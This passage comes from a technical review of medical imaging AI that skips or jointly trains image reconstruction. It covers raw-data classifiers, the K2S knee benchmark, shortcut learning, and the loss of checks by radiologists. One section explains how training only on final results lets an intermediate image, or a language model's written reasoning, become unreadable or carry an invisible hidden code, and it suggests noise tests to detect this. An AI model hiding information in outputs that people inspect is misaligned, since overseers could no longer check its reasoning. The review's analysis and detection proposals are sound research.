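k-MTR outperformed the network given undersampled images on eight of the experiment's 12 measurements, mostly by small margins, and the network given complete images on one. The undersampled images still contained ghost copies, so these results do not show how k-MTR compares with the usual method of reconstructing an image and then measuring it. k-MTR's predictions failed for some measurements at 16-fold acceleration.

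For coronary artery disease, k-MTR had an AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.682 and 0.708 for two image networks given complete images. This advantage must come from the training or from chance, because Zhang and colleagues calculated k-MTR's input from images of this kind and then removed three quarters of it, so the input can't contain anything that the images lack. If 7.4 percent of the 1,000 people in the test set had the disease, as in the whole group, there were 74 cases, and the standard error of the AUROC is roughly 0.03. That is about as large as k-MTR's lead over the better image network. For the other two conditions, high blood pressure and hypertension, k-MTR and the better image network were within 0.01 of each other.

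An earlier system from the same university, KMAE, did worse on most tasks than an image network of similar design (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *Classification, Regression and Segmentation directly from k-Space in Cardiac MRI*). In outlining the heart muscle, KMAE reached a Dice score of 0.884 and the image network 0.941. In separating people with a weakly pumping left ventricle from healthy ones, KMAE was right 69 percent of the time and the image network 78 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The two networks had nearly equal errors in estimating the ejection fraction and the volume of the full left ventricle. KMAE still performed well with less data, reaching a Dice score of 0.870 at 8-fold acceleration.

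Zhang, Stolt-Ansó and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free segmentation from undersampled k-space using transformers*, report an even steadier result, a Dice score of 0.90 at both 4-fold and 64-fold acceleration. A likely reason, which they point out, is that the heart is in much the same position in every scan in the collection, so a network can do fairly well by memorising a typical outline. Their network still beat two image networks that could have memorised the same outline. But a memorised outline is least accurate for patients with unusually shaped hearts, who may need the measurement most.

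### How finished images distort simulated raw data

All three heart experiments used simulated k-space, which the researchers made by applying a Fourier transform to finished images from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Zhang and colleagues explain that no real k-space dataset of this size comes with medical labels.

In *Implicit data crimes*, Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) showed how such a shortcut can inflate results. They processed real raw data in the ways that scanners and databases commonly do, then tested three reconstruction algorithms on the result. The processing made the algorithms look up to 48 percent better than they were.

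The lost phase is one cause. Most stored images contain only magnitudes, which are real numbers. If m(r) is real, the Fourier formula gives M(−k) the same magnitude as M(k) and the opposite phase, so each value on one side of the grid determines its counterpart on the other. A simulated scan that collects only one value from each pair, M(k) or M(−k), therefore loses no information, whereas a real scan would.

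Zero-padding has a similar effect. Many scanners surround the measured k-space with zeros to give the image more pixels. Suppose a scanner measures 100 columns and its software adds 50 empty ones on each side. A researcher who downloads the image and transforms it back gets 200 columns. If the researcher keeps 50 of them, mostly near the centre, the acceleration appears to be 4-fold. But if the scanner measured only 40 of those 50, the true acceleration is 2.5-fold. In experiments by Shimron and colleagues, a nominal 6-fold acceleration was really 4.1-fold or even 2.6-fold when the sampling pattern favoured the centre.

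JPEG compression also flatters the algorithms. It removes detail from the reference image as well, so the error score does not register the loss.

The heart researchers added an artificial phase to break the symmetry. The review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) warns that this does not guarantee good performance on real data, and that models trained on synthetic data need to be tested on real k-space.

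The breast study repeats the comparison with k-space simulated from finished images of the same patients. On complete real data, the hybrid and the standard image network performed about equally well, at 0.51 and 0.52. On simulated data, the hybrid led by 0.55 to 0.50. With only 63 examinations, the shift may be partly chance, but the simulated data alone might well have led a researcher to conclude that k-space beats images even in complete scans. At 16-fold acceleration, the hybrid led on both real and simulated data, which is further evidence that this lead does not depend on anything found only in real raw data.

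The CT experiment of Lee and colleagues used the finished image in a different way. Both of their networks detected bleeding better when the data were limited to the brightness range that radiologists use. To do this for SinoNet, the network that reads sinograms, they clipped the finished image to that range and calculated a sinogram from it. A real scanner has no simple way to do this before reconstruction, because each X-ray measurement adds up the absorption by skull and brain along a line. The realistic comparison for complete data is therefore between the image network with clipping, which had an AUROC of 0.972, and SinoNet without clipping, which had an AUROC of 0.918.

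SinoNet looked best when the scan used only a ninth of the X-ray angles, which could in theory cut the radiation dose by 89 percent. With clipping, it scored 0.942 and the image network 0.909, even though a learned reconstruction helped the image network. Without clipping, the scores were 0.899 and 0.885. The simulation left out the extra noise of a real low-dose scan. In a second task, recognising which of 16 body regions a slice shows, the image network was slightly more accurate, with 97.4 percent correct on complete data compared with SinoNet's 96.6 percent.

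### Does a better image lead to a better outline?

The K2S challenge, a 2022 competition, cast doubt on whether better reconstruction would restore any accuracy that image networks lose in fast scans. Tolpadi, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2023), in *K2S Challenge*, gave participants 300 knee scans for training and asked them to outline bones and cartilage in 50 others, using k-space at 8-fold acceleration. They received 12 submissions.

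The winning team, from Tübingen, connected a reconstruction network to an outlining network and finished with end-to-end training. It had the best Dice score, 0.910, but by far the worst images, which scored 0.217 on an index where 1 means identical to the complete image. The runner-up used a conventional reconstruction algorithm and scored 0.903 for its outlines and 0.693 for its images. The third team outlined the uncorrected images, which still contained ghosts, and scored 0.849. Within each of the top four entries, image quality correlated only weakly with outline quality across patients (0.28 at most).

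This seemed to favour training the steps together, but the teams' systems also differed in many other ways. Morshuis, Hein and Baumgartner, who had all been part of the winning team, repeated the comparison in *Understanding Benefits and Pitfalls of Current Methods* (2025), using the same type of network and the same training framework for every method. At 8-fold acceleration, the method they had won with scored 0.937, and a plain network on uncorrected images scored 0.938. A classical reconstruction followed by a separately trained outlining network scored highest, at 0.943, which was as good as the plain network with complete data.

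The differences are tiny. They were larger on a second set of knee scans, where joint training did worse. At 16-fold acceleration, the two methods that used joint training scored 0.816 and 0.811, while the end-to-end Tübingen method scored 0.838, the plain network 0.837, and the best separately trained method 0.843. Morshuis and colleagues also found no correlation between the quality of the images and that of the outlines. The best methods all used a reconstruction that stayed consistent with the measured k-space, as in VarNet-Seg.

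Joint training did help VarNet-Seg at 8-fold acceleration, possibly because knee bones and cartilage are large and always in roughly the same place, while prostate lesions are small and can appear anywhere in the gland. Even at 32-fold acceleration, every method in the first set of scans scored about 0.93.

### Complete scans and fast scans

The table lists the raw-data network's score first and the image network's second. The SinoNet figures are those with clipping.

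| Task and system | Raw data | Measure | Complete data | Reduced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours, hybrid | real | Dice | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.23 / 0.07 (16-fold) |
| Prostate lesions, VarNet-Seg | real | AUROC | 0.750 / 0.765 | 0.633 / 0.635 (8-fold) |
| Prostate cancer risk, kViT | real | AUROC | 0.782 / 0.801 | 0.770 / 0.703 (16-fold) |
| Knee injuries, kViT | real | AUROC | 0.845 / 0.890 | 0.822 / 0.801 (10-fold) |
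| Brain bleeding, SinoNet | simulated | AUROC | 0.951 / 0.972 | 0.942 / 0.909 (one ninth of the angles) |

With complete data, the image network matches or beats the raw-data network in accuracy in every row. On this evidence, a hospital that already has a complete scan would gain no accuracy by skipping the image.

In fast scans, networks that start from raw data usually lose less accuracy than networks that start from images, but several of these comparisons gave the image-based networks uncorrected images. Results are mixed when the images are properly reconstructed. VarNet-Seg produced better outlines and SinoNet detected more bleeding, but the usual sequence of separate steps did best in the knee benchmark. Some of the advantages of using raw data also have little practical value, because the networks are still too inaccurate for clinical use.

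Raw data might still contain signs of disease that images lack, but these experiments would probably have missed them. The reference answers for breast tumours, prostate lesions and brain bleeding came from radiologists who had looked at images, so if a network had found a cancer invisible in the image, that would have counted as an error. The heart experiments included diagnosed conditions, such as earlier heart attacks, but their k-space came from finished images and so contained no extra information. A proper test would need raw data recorded by a scanner, from patients diagnosed by something other than the scan, such as a biopsy.

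## Why do intermediate steps lose their meaning when a pipeline is trained as a whole?

The team that won the K2S challenge produced the best outlines of knee bones and cartilage but by far the worst images. Its pipeline still contained a step that produced an image, but the last phase of training scored only the outlines. A short mathematical argument shows why nothing in such training keeps that step's output recognizable as an image.

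### Three ways to train

*Task adapted reconstruction for inverse problems* (Adler, Lunz and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of training a two-step pipeline. The reconstruction step, R, turns raw data into an image, and the task step, T, turns the image into a diagnosis or an outline. The pipeline computes T(R(data)).

In sequential training, the engineer first trains R alone to make accurate images, then freezes it and trains T. T should be trained on R's images rather than perfect ones, because a network can fail on images that differ from its training examples.

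End-to-end training minimizes only the diagnostic error, while joint training minimizes a weighted sum of the diagnostic error and the image error. As the weight on the image error approaches 100 percent, joint training approaches sequential training.

### Any reversible scrambling scores the same

Suppose end-to-end training has found an R and a T that together make the best possible diagnoses. Now take any reversible scrambling of the image, S, and the calculation that undoes it, S⁻¹. Add S to the end of the first step and S⁻¹ to the beginning of the second. For any scan,

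T(S⁻¹(S(R(data)))) = T(R(data)).

Every patient gets the same diagnosis as before, so the diagnostic error is also the same. That error is the only measure end-to-end training uses, so the two pipelines count as equally good, although one passes on an image and the other passes on scrambled numbers.

Suppose the diagnosis for the two-pixel picture with brightness 7 and 3 depends on whether the left pixel is brighter. The three pipelines in the table all give the correct answer for this and every other two-pixel picture.

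| Output of the first step | Rule in the second step | Answer | Squared error in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 (the picture) | Is the first number larger? | yes | 0 |
| 3 and 7 (mirrored) | Is the second number larger? | yes | 32 |
| 10 and 4 (sum and difference) | Is the second number above zero? | yes | 10 |

The mirrored version is the most dangerous of these for a person checking the image, because it looks like an ordinary picture but shows the bright spot on the wrong side.

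The last column shows that in joint training, giving the image error any weight breaks the tie between the three pipelines, and the one with the true picture does best. Adler and colleagues point out that a very small weight on the image can therefore lead to a different result from no weight. With such a weight, ideal training would choose the pipeline with the most accurate image among all those with the best diagnoses.

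A reversible scrambling preserves the information, so someone who knew S could recover the picture. End-to-end training doesn't require the first step to preserve that information. For this diagnosis, the first step could output just the difference, 4, and drop the sum. The pipeline would still be right every time, but nobody could recover 7 and 3 from the difference alone.

The same argument applies when the intermediate step is a list of named findings, or the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, instead of an image. The conditions are that training rewards only the final result and that the later steps can adapt.

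### Why the image rarely disappears completely

The scrambling argument shows that nothing in the training objective keeps the image readable, but training won't necessarily make it unreadable. Training changes a network in small steps from its starting point, and only where a change reduces the error. If an engineer first trains R to make good images, the pipeline starts close to a readable solution and may stay fairly near it.

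The design of the second network also matters. As the breast tumour experiment showed, networks with small filters do badly when every value depends on the whole picture. If T is a network of this kind, it probably can't undo a scrambling that spreads each point across the whole grid, so training would tend to keep neighbouring pixels together even without an image error. Small filters wouldn't prevent milder changes, such as altered contrast or exaggerated edges.

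The winning K2S method, RegSeg, had the first kind of protection but little else. Morshuis and colleagues report that the team trained the reconstruction and outlining networks separately for the first half of the training, and then end to end. The outlining network also received the uncorrected image, with zeros in place of the missing data. The reconstructed image therefore did not have to contain the whole knee, because the outlining network could find the knee in the uncorrected image.

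### Is the image a bottleneck?

Engineers often justify training across steps by the risk that reconstruction discards something the diagnosis needs, which no later step can get back. The theorem behind this is the data-processing inequality. If y is the disease label, x the raw data and f any calculation on the data, then

I(y; x) ≥ I(y; f(x)),

where I is the mutual information, as in the search for sampling patterns. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, give the matching statement about accuracy. For two classes, the best possible classifier that receives f(x) makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier that receives x.

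Under the inequality, processing can't add information, but the two sides can be equal. Adler and colleagues prove that they are equal for many standard reconstructions. They reject as flawed the bottleneck argument, which they first present as a reason to expect joint training to do better.

Their Proposition 1 divides the raw data into a part that some image could have produced and a remainder that no image could produce. Suppose a scanner measures the left pixel, the right pixel and their sum, and records 7, 3 and 10.3. Because of noise, the first two numbers don't add up to the third. The nearest consistent set is 7.1, 3.1 and 10.2, which leaves a remainder of −0.1, −0.1 and 0.1. If the noise follows a bell curve and is equally strong in all three measurements, the remainder contains no information about the pixels, so a reconstruction that outputs 7.1 and 3.1 loses no information about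 them.

The proposition sets two conditions:

- Once the consistent part is known, the remainder must contain no further information about the body.
- The reconstruction must give different images for different consistent data.

If both hold, the image contains all the information about the body that is in the raw data. A corollary extends this to the diagnosis, provided the disease affects the raw data only through what the image depicts. With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, filtered back projection, the classic CT algorithm, meets the conditions as long as its filter doesn't set any frequency to zero. In undersampled MRI, the inverse Fourier transform also meets them if the missing samples are filled with zeros and the image keeps its phase.

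A fixed, untrained reconstruction followed by one trained network could therefore copy any end-to-end system, because in principle the network could undo the reconstruction and then do whatever the end-to-end system does. Adler and colleagues conclude that if end-to-end training still gives better results, the reason must be the design of the networks or the way they learn.

The bottleneck argument does apply when different raw data lead to the same image. An image that keeps only the magnitude shows 4 and −4 as the same value. A filter that removes the highest frequencies may erase a fine crack from an image of a bone, and a learned reconstruction may turn both a faint lesion and random noise into the same smooth tissue. Low-dose CT also breaks the first condition slightly. With so few X-ray photons, the strength of the noise depends on how much the body absorbs, so the remainder contains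 a little information.

### When losing information helps

A step that discards information can still make a diagnosis more accurate. Lee and colleagues' networks for detecting brain bleeding improved when the researchers cut the data down to the brightness range that radiologists use. This is consistent with the inequality, which concerns the best possible classifier, whereas real classifiers learn from a limited number of examples.

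Turgeman and Tirer prove this for a simple case. Each example consists of n numbers, and the two classes form two clouds of points around opposite centres. The classifier estimates each centre by averaging N training examples, then assigns a new example to the nearer one. Its error rate is approximately

Q( √s / √(1 + (1 + n/2s)/N + n/(4sN²)) ),

where s measures how far apart the clouds are compared with their width, and Q(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds t. The processing step reduces n without bringing the centres closer together. This always lowers the error rate in the formula, however large N is.

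With s = 2.25 and 100 training examples per class, reducing n from 2,000 to 1,000 lowers the error rate from about 26 to 20 percent. With 10,000 examples per class, the same reduction in n lowers it only from 7.1 to 6.9 percent, close to the best possible classifier's 6.7 percent. The data-processing inequality is less informative about a real system when there are fewer training examples, and most of the medical experiments so far had only a few hundred patients.

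The processing step helps by simplifying the data, and its result doesn't need to be readable, so this isn't an argument for keeping the reconstructed image. Turgeman and Tirer also tested ordinary neural networks on noisy photographs. Removing the noise before classification reduced errors, but converting the photographs into lists of numbers with no fixed meaning for people reduced them further. They suspect that which method works better might change for tasks that depend on position, such as finding objects in a picture.

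### Handwritten digits

Adler and colleagues tested the three kinds of training on a toy problem, recognising handwritten digits from simulated CT data. Each digit was a picture of 784 pixels, and the simulated scanner took only 125 noisy measurements of it, 25 from each of five angles. The table shows the share of digits each pipeline recognised and the error in its intermediate image.

| Training | Accuracy | Image error |
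|---|---|---|
| Separate, with a classifier trained on true pictures | 93.61% | 9.0 |
| Sequential, with further training on reconstructed pictures | 96.01% | 9.0 |
| Joint, almost all weight on the image | 96.61% | 9.0 |
| Joint, equal weights | 97.00% | 9.2 |
| Joint, 1 percent of the weight on the image | 96.74% | 12.8 |
| End-to-end | 96.70% | 19.7 |

A classifier that received the true pictures scored 97.76 percent, which is roughly the most that any of these pipelines could hope for.

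The largest improvement, 2.4 percentage points, came from training the classifier on reconstructed images, which left the images unchanged. Joint training with equal weights added another point and hardly changed the images. End-to-end training more than doubled the image error and was 0.3 points less accurate than joint training, a gap small enough that another training run might reverse it. These results don't suggest that allowing more image error improved accuracy.

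The image error of 19.7 probably understates how much end-to-end training can degrade an image, because Adler and colleagues had first trained the reconstruction to make good pictures. In a second experiment, they skipped this step and trained the pipeline on only 100 simulated CT scans of the brain to outline the grey matter. When they put almost all the weight on the outline, the pipeline produced a usable outline but an image they called "useless". With somewhat more weight on the image, the picture became recognisable but exaggerated the contrast between grey and white matter. The exaggerated contrast shows which feature the outlining network relied on, but it could mislead a doctor who took it for a property of the tissue.

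Joint training may succeed because the image provides extra guidance. In the digit experiment, each example gives the classifier a single label, while the true picture gives the reconstruction 784 brightness values to match. Schönlieb and Shumaylov stress that in the brain experiment, equal weighting led to better outlines than training for the outlines alone. Adler and colleagues do not prove that joint training should do better, and they describe the question as open.

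Anyone reusing the published settings should check whether the weight C applies to the diagnosis or the image. In the equations of Adler and colleagues, C is the weight on the diagnosis, so end-to-end training is C = 1. The caption of their results table puts end-to-end training at C = 0, and the results fit the caption, so C is the weight on the image in the table and the figures. Schönlieb and Shumaylov's lecture notes contain the same contradiction between a figure caption and an equation.

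### Can an outsider still use the image?

Image error measures how much two pictures differ, pixel by pixel. A more practical test is whether someone outside the pipeline can still use the image. In *Task-Adaptive Low-Dose CT Reconstruction*, Sefercioglu, Unal and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated low-dose versions of 131 CT scans. They trained a network to outline the liver and its tumours on the original, full-dose images. Then, without training it further, they gave it images from several kinds of reconstruction.

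The researchers trained a reconstruction network jointly with a new outlining network and compared this with their own method, which uses the frozen outlining network during training instead. In their method, the reconstruction network still learns from both the image error and the outline error, but the outlining network can't adapt to the reconstruction.

The table gives the frozen network's Dice score for each kind of image. It also gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of image quality in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels means the squared error is one tenth as large.

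| Images | Weight on the outline | PSNR | Dice score of the frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed low-dose scan | – | 24.9 | 0.03 |
| Reconstruction trained for image quality alone | 0% | 36.0 | 0.28 |
| Joint training | 10% | 30.9 | 0.33 |
| Joint training | 50% | 31.7 | 0.01 |
| Joint training | 90% | 22.0 | 0.0004 |
| Training with the frozen network | 10% | 32.2 | 0.63 |
| Training with the frozen network | 50% | 30.7 | 0.71 |
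| Training with the frozen network | 90% | 31.2 | 0.71 |
| Full-dose scan | – | – | 0.87 |

As the weight on the outline rose, the images from joint training became useless to the frozen network. These scores measure how well a network outside the joint system can use the images, not the joint system's own accuracy, which Sefercioglu and colleagues don't report. The joint system has its own outlining network, which was trained together with the reconstruction and may have outlined the strange images very well. The low scores may not matter if a hospital only wants the outline, but they matter a great deal if it also wants to show the image to a radiologist or check the outline with other software.

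The outsider here is a network, and networks sometimes fail because of small changes a person would barely notice. But the researchers also saw the damage themselves, and describe the images from the two higher weights as having lost significant diagnostic detail.

PSNR would not have revealed the problem. The jointly trained images at 50 percent had less than a quarter of the squared error of the unprocessed scans, but the frozen network did worse on them than on the unprocessed scans. The reconstruction trained for image quality alone had the best PSNR but a Dice score of only 0.28. BM3D, an older denoising method that uses no neural network, had a lower PSNR of 34.2 and a Dice score of 0.63.

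Equal weights ruined the image in the liver experiment but did almost no harm to the digits, probably because the image error and the task error are in different units. In the digit experiment, the image error was about 9 and the classification error about 0.1, so the image dominated the equally weighted sum. In the liver experiment, a PSNR of 31.7 corresponds to an image error of about 0.0007 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. The outline error is 1 minus the Dice score and can easily be several hundred times as large, so a 50 percent weight gave the image almost no influence. An engineer who wants to keep the image readable has to compare the sizes of the two errors when choosing the weights.

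### What a frozen network protects

Freezing the second step helps because scrambling the image leaves the final answer unharmed only if the second step can learn to undo it. With a frozen rule such as "Is the first number larger?", the mirrored image gives the wrong answer, so training will steer the first step away from producing it.

However, a frozen network protects only the features it uses. The same rule gives the same answer for 7 and 3 as for 12 and 8, so the overall brightness could drift without affecting the diagnosis. The lung nodule system neglected the rest of the chest for a similar reason. Only the image error protects the parts of a picture that the task doesn't use.

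The score of 0.71 is also not fully independent, because the same network guided the training and produced the score. The reconstruction could have learned patterns that this network responds to and others don't. The frozen network had no part in training the joint models, so a fair comparison would need a third network, or radiologists, not involved in training either kind of model.

### A camera pipeline that kept its image

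Joint training doesn't have to spoil the image. Digital camera sensors record only one colour at each pixel. In *Dem2TA*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) jointly trained a network that fills in the missing colours and a second network that outlines objects in the resulting photograph. They kept an error term for the image during training.

They tried a large and a small version of the first network. With the large one, the PSNR of the reconstructed colours stayed at 44.7 decibels while the outline score (the shared area of the two outlines as a percentage of their combined area) rose from 76.9 to 80.0. With the small one, the outline score rose from 77.1 to 80.5, but PSNR fell from 44.2 to 42.8. The large network has five times as many parameters, so it may have had enough capacity for both aims, although two networks are not enough to establish this.

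Very little of the improvement came from changing the photograph. The score was 77.3 when only the second network learned and 77.4 when both did. It rose to 80.0 after Chen and colleagues added further training targets, which pushed the first network's internal numbers towards those of two networks that already recognised objects. As with the digits, the pipeline could become more accurate while still producing a good picture.

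### Pictures that look normal

An intermediate image can also look right and still carry information that no viewer can see. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) report this finding in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. (Steganography means hiding a message in something that looks innocent.) CycleGAN trains one network to turn an aerial photograph into a street map and another to turn the map back into a photograph. The map must look real, and the second photograph must match the first.

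These two demands conflict because a map doesn't show details such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, so many different photographs correspond to the same map. Even so, the second photograph was almost identical to the first. In one example, the first photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as plain grey, but the dots reappeared exactly in the second photograph.

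The first network had hidden the missing details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern. This is easy because nobody can see the difference between brightness 200 and 201 on a scale of 256 levels. If one stands for "dot" and the other for "no dot", each pixel can store hidden information. When Chu and colleagues added random noise of about three brightness levels to the map, which is also invisible, recovery of the photograph failed. Saving the map as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail, had the same effect.

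Training rewarded the system for producing a realistic map and an accurate photograph, and it achieved both with a hidden code, though nobody had designed it to hide anything. Chu and colleagues warn that training objectives spanning several networks can generally produce such effects.

A jointly trained medical pipeline has a similar objective, with one term for the image and another for what the next network can extract from it. The image term does little to prevent a faint code, because noise of three brightness levels corresponds to a PSNR of 38.6 decibels, which is less error than even the best reconstruction in the liver experiment already had. Hiding a diagnosis also takes far less space than hiding a photograph. In principle, the first network could work out the diagnosis from the raw data and pass it on as an invisible mark in an otherwise normal image. A radiologist would then approve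 a picture that had little to do with the diagnosis. No such code was reported in the medical experiments described so far, but a normal-looking image does not rule one out.

In *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023), Utz, Weise and colleagues found the same effect in medical research images. They used CycleGAN to turn drawings of cell nuclei into artificial microscope images for training other software. In an extreme case, the artificial image showed a single nucleus, but the second network recovered the complete drawing with all its nuclei almost perfectly. Software trained on such pairs would learn to mark nuclei that the image doesn't show.

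During training, the researchers removed the finest half of the detail from each image before passing it to the second network. The filtered images looked almost the same but could no longer carry a faint code. The artificial images still didn't always match the original drawings, but the drawings that the second network recovered now matched the images, so the researchers could use the recovered drawings as labels instead. Software trained on the filtered system's output found real nuclei more reliably, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed nuclei and false alarms) 5.4 percentage points higher.

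The same idea can be used to test a finished pipeline. An engineer can add invisible noise to the intermediate image, or compress it slightly, and run the next step again. If the diagnosis changes, it depended on something a person could not have seen in the image. This doesn't prove that the image carries hidden information, because the network may just be fragile.

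## What can people no longer check when no image exists?

A direct-inference system for the knee gives a radiologist only a number, such as a 0.83 probability that the meniscus is torn. If she also had an image, even one that might carry a hidden code, she could check a number she doubted by looking for the tear, which usually appears as a bright line running through the dark cartilage to its surface. If she saw no such line, she could overrule the program.

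Without an image, a doctor can still examine the knee again, order another scan or run a second program on the same data. The second program is a weak check if it learned from the same scans as the first, because it may have learned the same errors.

Du and colleagues point out that many systems that skip reconstruction still hold a rough picture inside. An engineer could save that picture, but if it was made from 8 percent of k-space, not seeing a tear in it would be weak evidence that there is no tear.

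Missed disease is even harder to check for. The largest lesion that González-Cebrián and colleagues' gradient-free protocol missed measured 0.26 millilitres. They could report its size and print the slice that contained it because they had placed the lesions in simulated brains themselves, whereas a clinic with such a scanner would have no image to check for missed lesions.

### When the scan itself goes wrong

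Radiologists also notice faults in the scan, such as signs that the patient moved or distortion around a metal implant. They can even notice that the file belongs to someone else, for example if it shows two kidneys and the patient has had one removed. A classifier returns a probability for any grid of numbers of the right size, including a scan of the wrong body part, unless someone has built in a separate check.

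In *Age, Motion, Medical, and Psychiatric Associations With Incidental Findings in Brain MRI* (Tobe, Tu and colleagues, 2024), neuroradiologists wrote reports on the brain scans of 4,072 research volunteers and recorded whether movement had seriously affected each scan. The researchers also examined the Euler number, an automated measure that reflects how many holes appear in the brain surface that software computes from a scan. Movement tends to produce more holes. This measure could save radiologists some work, but the software still needs an image to compute the surface.

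Some checks still work on raw data. Lee and colleagues' sinogram network recognised body regions well, so similar software could flag a head scan filed as an abdomen. A scanner can also measure the noise in its own signal and withhold a result when there is too much. This check would matter for the cheap scanners González-Cebrián and colleagues propose. When the team added heavy noise to the simulated signals, the AUROC of their better detector fell from about 0.95 to about 0.6.

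These checks catch the faults an engineer has thought of. An image can also reveal unexpected faults, as Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) found in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. Photoacoustic scanners send laser pulses into the body and record the ultrasound that the warmed tissue gives off. The researchers compared four devices of the same model. Broken sensors in one device left streaks across its images. In another, every eighth sensor registered its signal slightly too early, which produced a different pattern of streaks. Once engineers know about such faults, they can probably test for them using only the raw signal.

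### Findings nobody asked about

A 50-year-old man in Sweden had an MRI scan because a blood test suggested a raised risk of prostate cancer. The scan showed a tumour that reached about halfway around his rectum, and surgeons operated on it. A direct-inference system trained to detect prostate cancer would have returned a score for his prostate, but no image in which someone could have seen the rectal tumour.

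His case comes from *Incidental findings on prostate MRI in a population-based screening setting* (Huang, Dang and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 1,202 reports from Swedish screening programmes. About one man in ten had an incidental finding, meaning one unrelated to the reason for the scan, and 17 men (1.4 percent) had one that clearly mattered. Radiologists suspected a rectal tumour in four men, a bladder tumour in four, and cancer that had spread to the bones in two.

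The table compares these results with those from Tobe and colleagues for the brain, from *Prevalence and Significance of Incidental Findings in Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging* for prostate patients outside screening, and from *Incidental findings associated with MRI of the hand and wrist*.

| MRI scans | Any incidental finding | Findings that mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, adult volunteers | 54.9% | 7.1% needed referral, 1.0% urgent referral |
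| Brain, child volunteers | 9.6% | 1.6% needed referral, 0.2% urgent referral |
| Prostate, screening | 9.9% | 1.4% |
| Prostate, patients | 67.5% | 1.8% |
| Hand and wrist, patients | 22.9% | 3.1% needed investigation or treatment |

CT scans turn up such findings too. *Report-Documented Frequency and Spectrum of Incidental Findings on Emergency Abdominopelvic Computed Tomography* counted them in 138 of 705 emergency scans (19.6 percent) at a Saudi hospital. *Emergency CT KUB*, a study from Qatar, found them in more than half of its kidney and urinary tract scans. It also cites North American research that found significant ones in 12.7 percent of 5,383 scans.

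The first column of percentages depends heavily on the patients' age and on which findings radiologists record. Even within the Swedish programmes, the share of men with only minor findings ranged from 5.8 to 13 percent across regions. The second column is more useful, but a referral doesn't necessarily help the patient, and Huang and colleagues had no information on what happened to the men with suspected tumours.

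Most incidental findings can go unreported without loss. In the Swedish study, 87 percent were of little or no importance, mainly hernias and small pouches in the bowel wall. A Swedish guideline of February 2025 advises radiologists to report only clearly relevant incidental findings in prostate screening, because the men agreed only to prostate screening, follow-up tests can cause anxiety and physical harm, and the extra work would be substantial without any proven health benefit. But a radiologist has to see both the hernia and the rectal tumour to decide to report only the tumour.

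Training a detector for each of these conditions would be hard, because the reports on the volunteers' brains described about 196 distinct types of finding, many of them rare. At the rate of four suspected rectal tumours in 1,202 prostate scans, collecting 100 examples would take about 30,000 scans. With learned acquisition, the scanner might not have collected the data that would show the tumour.

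### The scan as a record

Doctors also use images after the diagnosis, for example to check whether something has changed. When some of the brain volunteers came back for further scans, the radiologists could consult the earlier ones, but a finding from the first report still reappeared in a later report only 75 percent of the time within a year, and 50 percent of the time after three years or more. If a cyst is missing from the second report, a doctor can open both scans to find out whether it has gone or the second reader left it out. If the record holds only a score of 0.3 from last year and 0.5 from this year, the doctor can't tell from the scores whether the disease has progressed or the change has another cause, such as the patient's position in the scanner or a software update.

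People can also use old images to answer new questions. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists re-examined prostate scans to look for incidental findings and found some in 53 percent. When a patient has a cancer that was missed on an earlier scan, an independent expert can judge from the image whether the tumour was already visible. That judgement matters to a court and to a hospital that wants to avoid repeating the mistake. Without an image, running the same classifier again on the stored data would only return the same score.

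Images are also used later to label data for training new models, and direct inference itself depends on those labels. Yen and colleagues used knee scans from a collection described in 2018, and another team published the labels for ligament and meniscus injuries in 2021. For the prostate scans, "clinically significant cancer" meant a lesion that a radiologist had given a suspicion score of at least 3 out of 5. If scanners that produce no images replaced ordinary ones, developers would have to take their labels from biopsies, operations or years of follow-up. A biopsy is better evidence of cancer than a radiologist's opinion, but few people to whom the system gave a low score would have one, so developers would learn little about the cases their system misses.

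Some of these uses survive if a hospital keeps complete raw data.

### How researchers found false cues

In shortcut learning, a classifier can score well by relying on something that correlates with the disease in its training data but isn't a sign of it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of those from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUROC of 0.861 on the two sets combined.

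A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two. On X-rays from only one hospital at a time, where identifying the hospital can't help, it scored 0.805 and 0.733, and on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of X-rays from the first two. The researchers then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. A network trained with a tenfold difference did better than one trained on a balanced set when tested on X-rays from the two hospitals, but not on those from Indiana.

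All these tests use only labels, scores and the name of the hospital, so researchers could repeat them on a system that reads k-space. Zech and colleagues needed pictures only to find out which features identified the hospital. They drew heat maps over the X-rays, which highlighted features such as the markers for a patient's left or right side.

Two years later, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated networks of the kind that other groups had reported as accurate detectors of COVID-19, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They followed common practice for their first training set, taking X-rays of COVID-19 patients from figures in publications and from websites, and the other X-rays from the NIH. Any difference between the sources therefore also separated patients with COVID-19 from those without it. The networks lost half of their predictive performance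 on X-rays from other sources.

That result revealed a problem but not its cause. Heat maps highlighted side markers, arrows drawn on the published images, and the edges of the picture. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to alter X-rays to resemble those in the other group. It changed the lungs, as it should, but it often added or removed markers too. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray shifted the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top of the picture also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because patients' positions differed between the sources.

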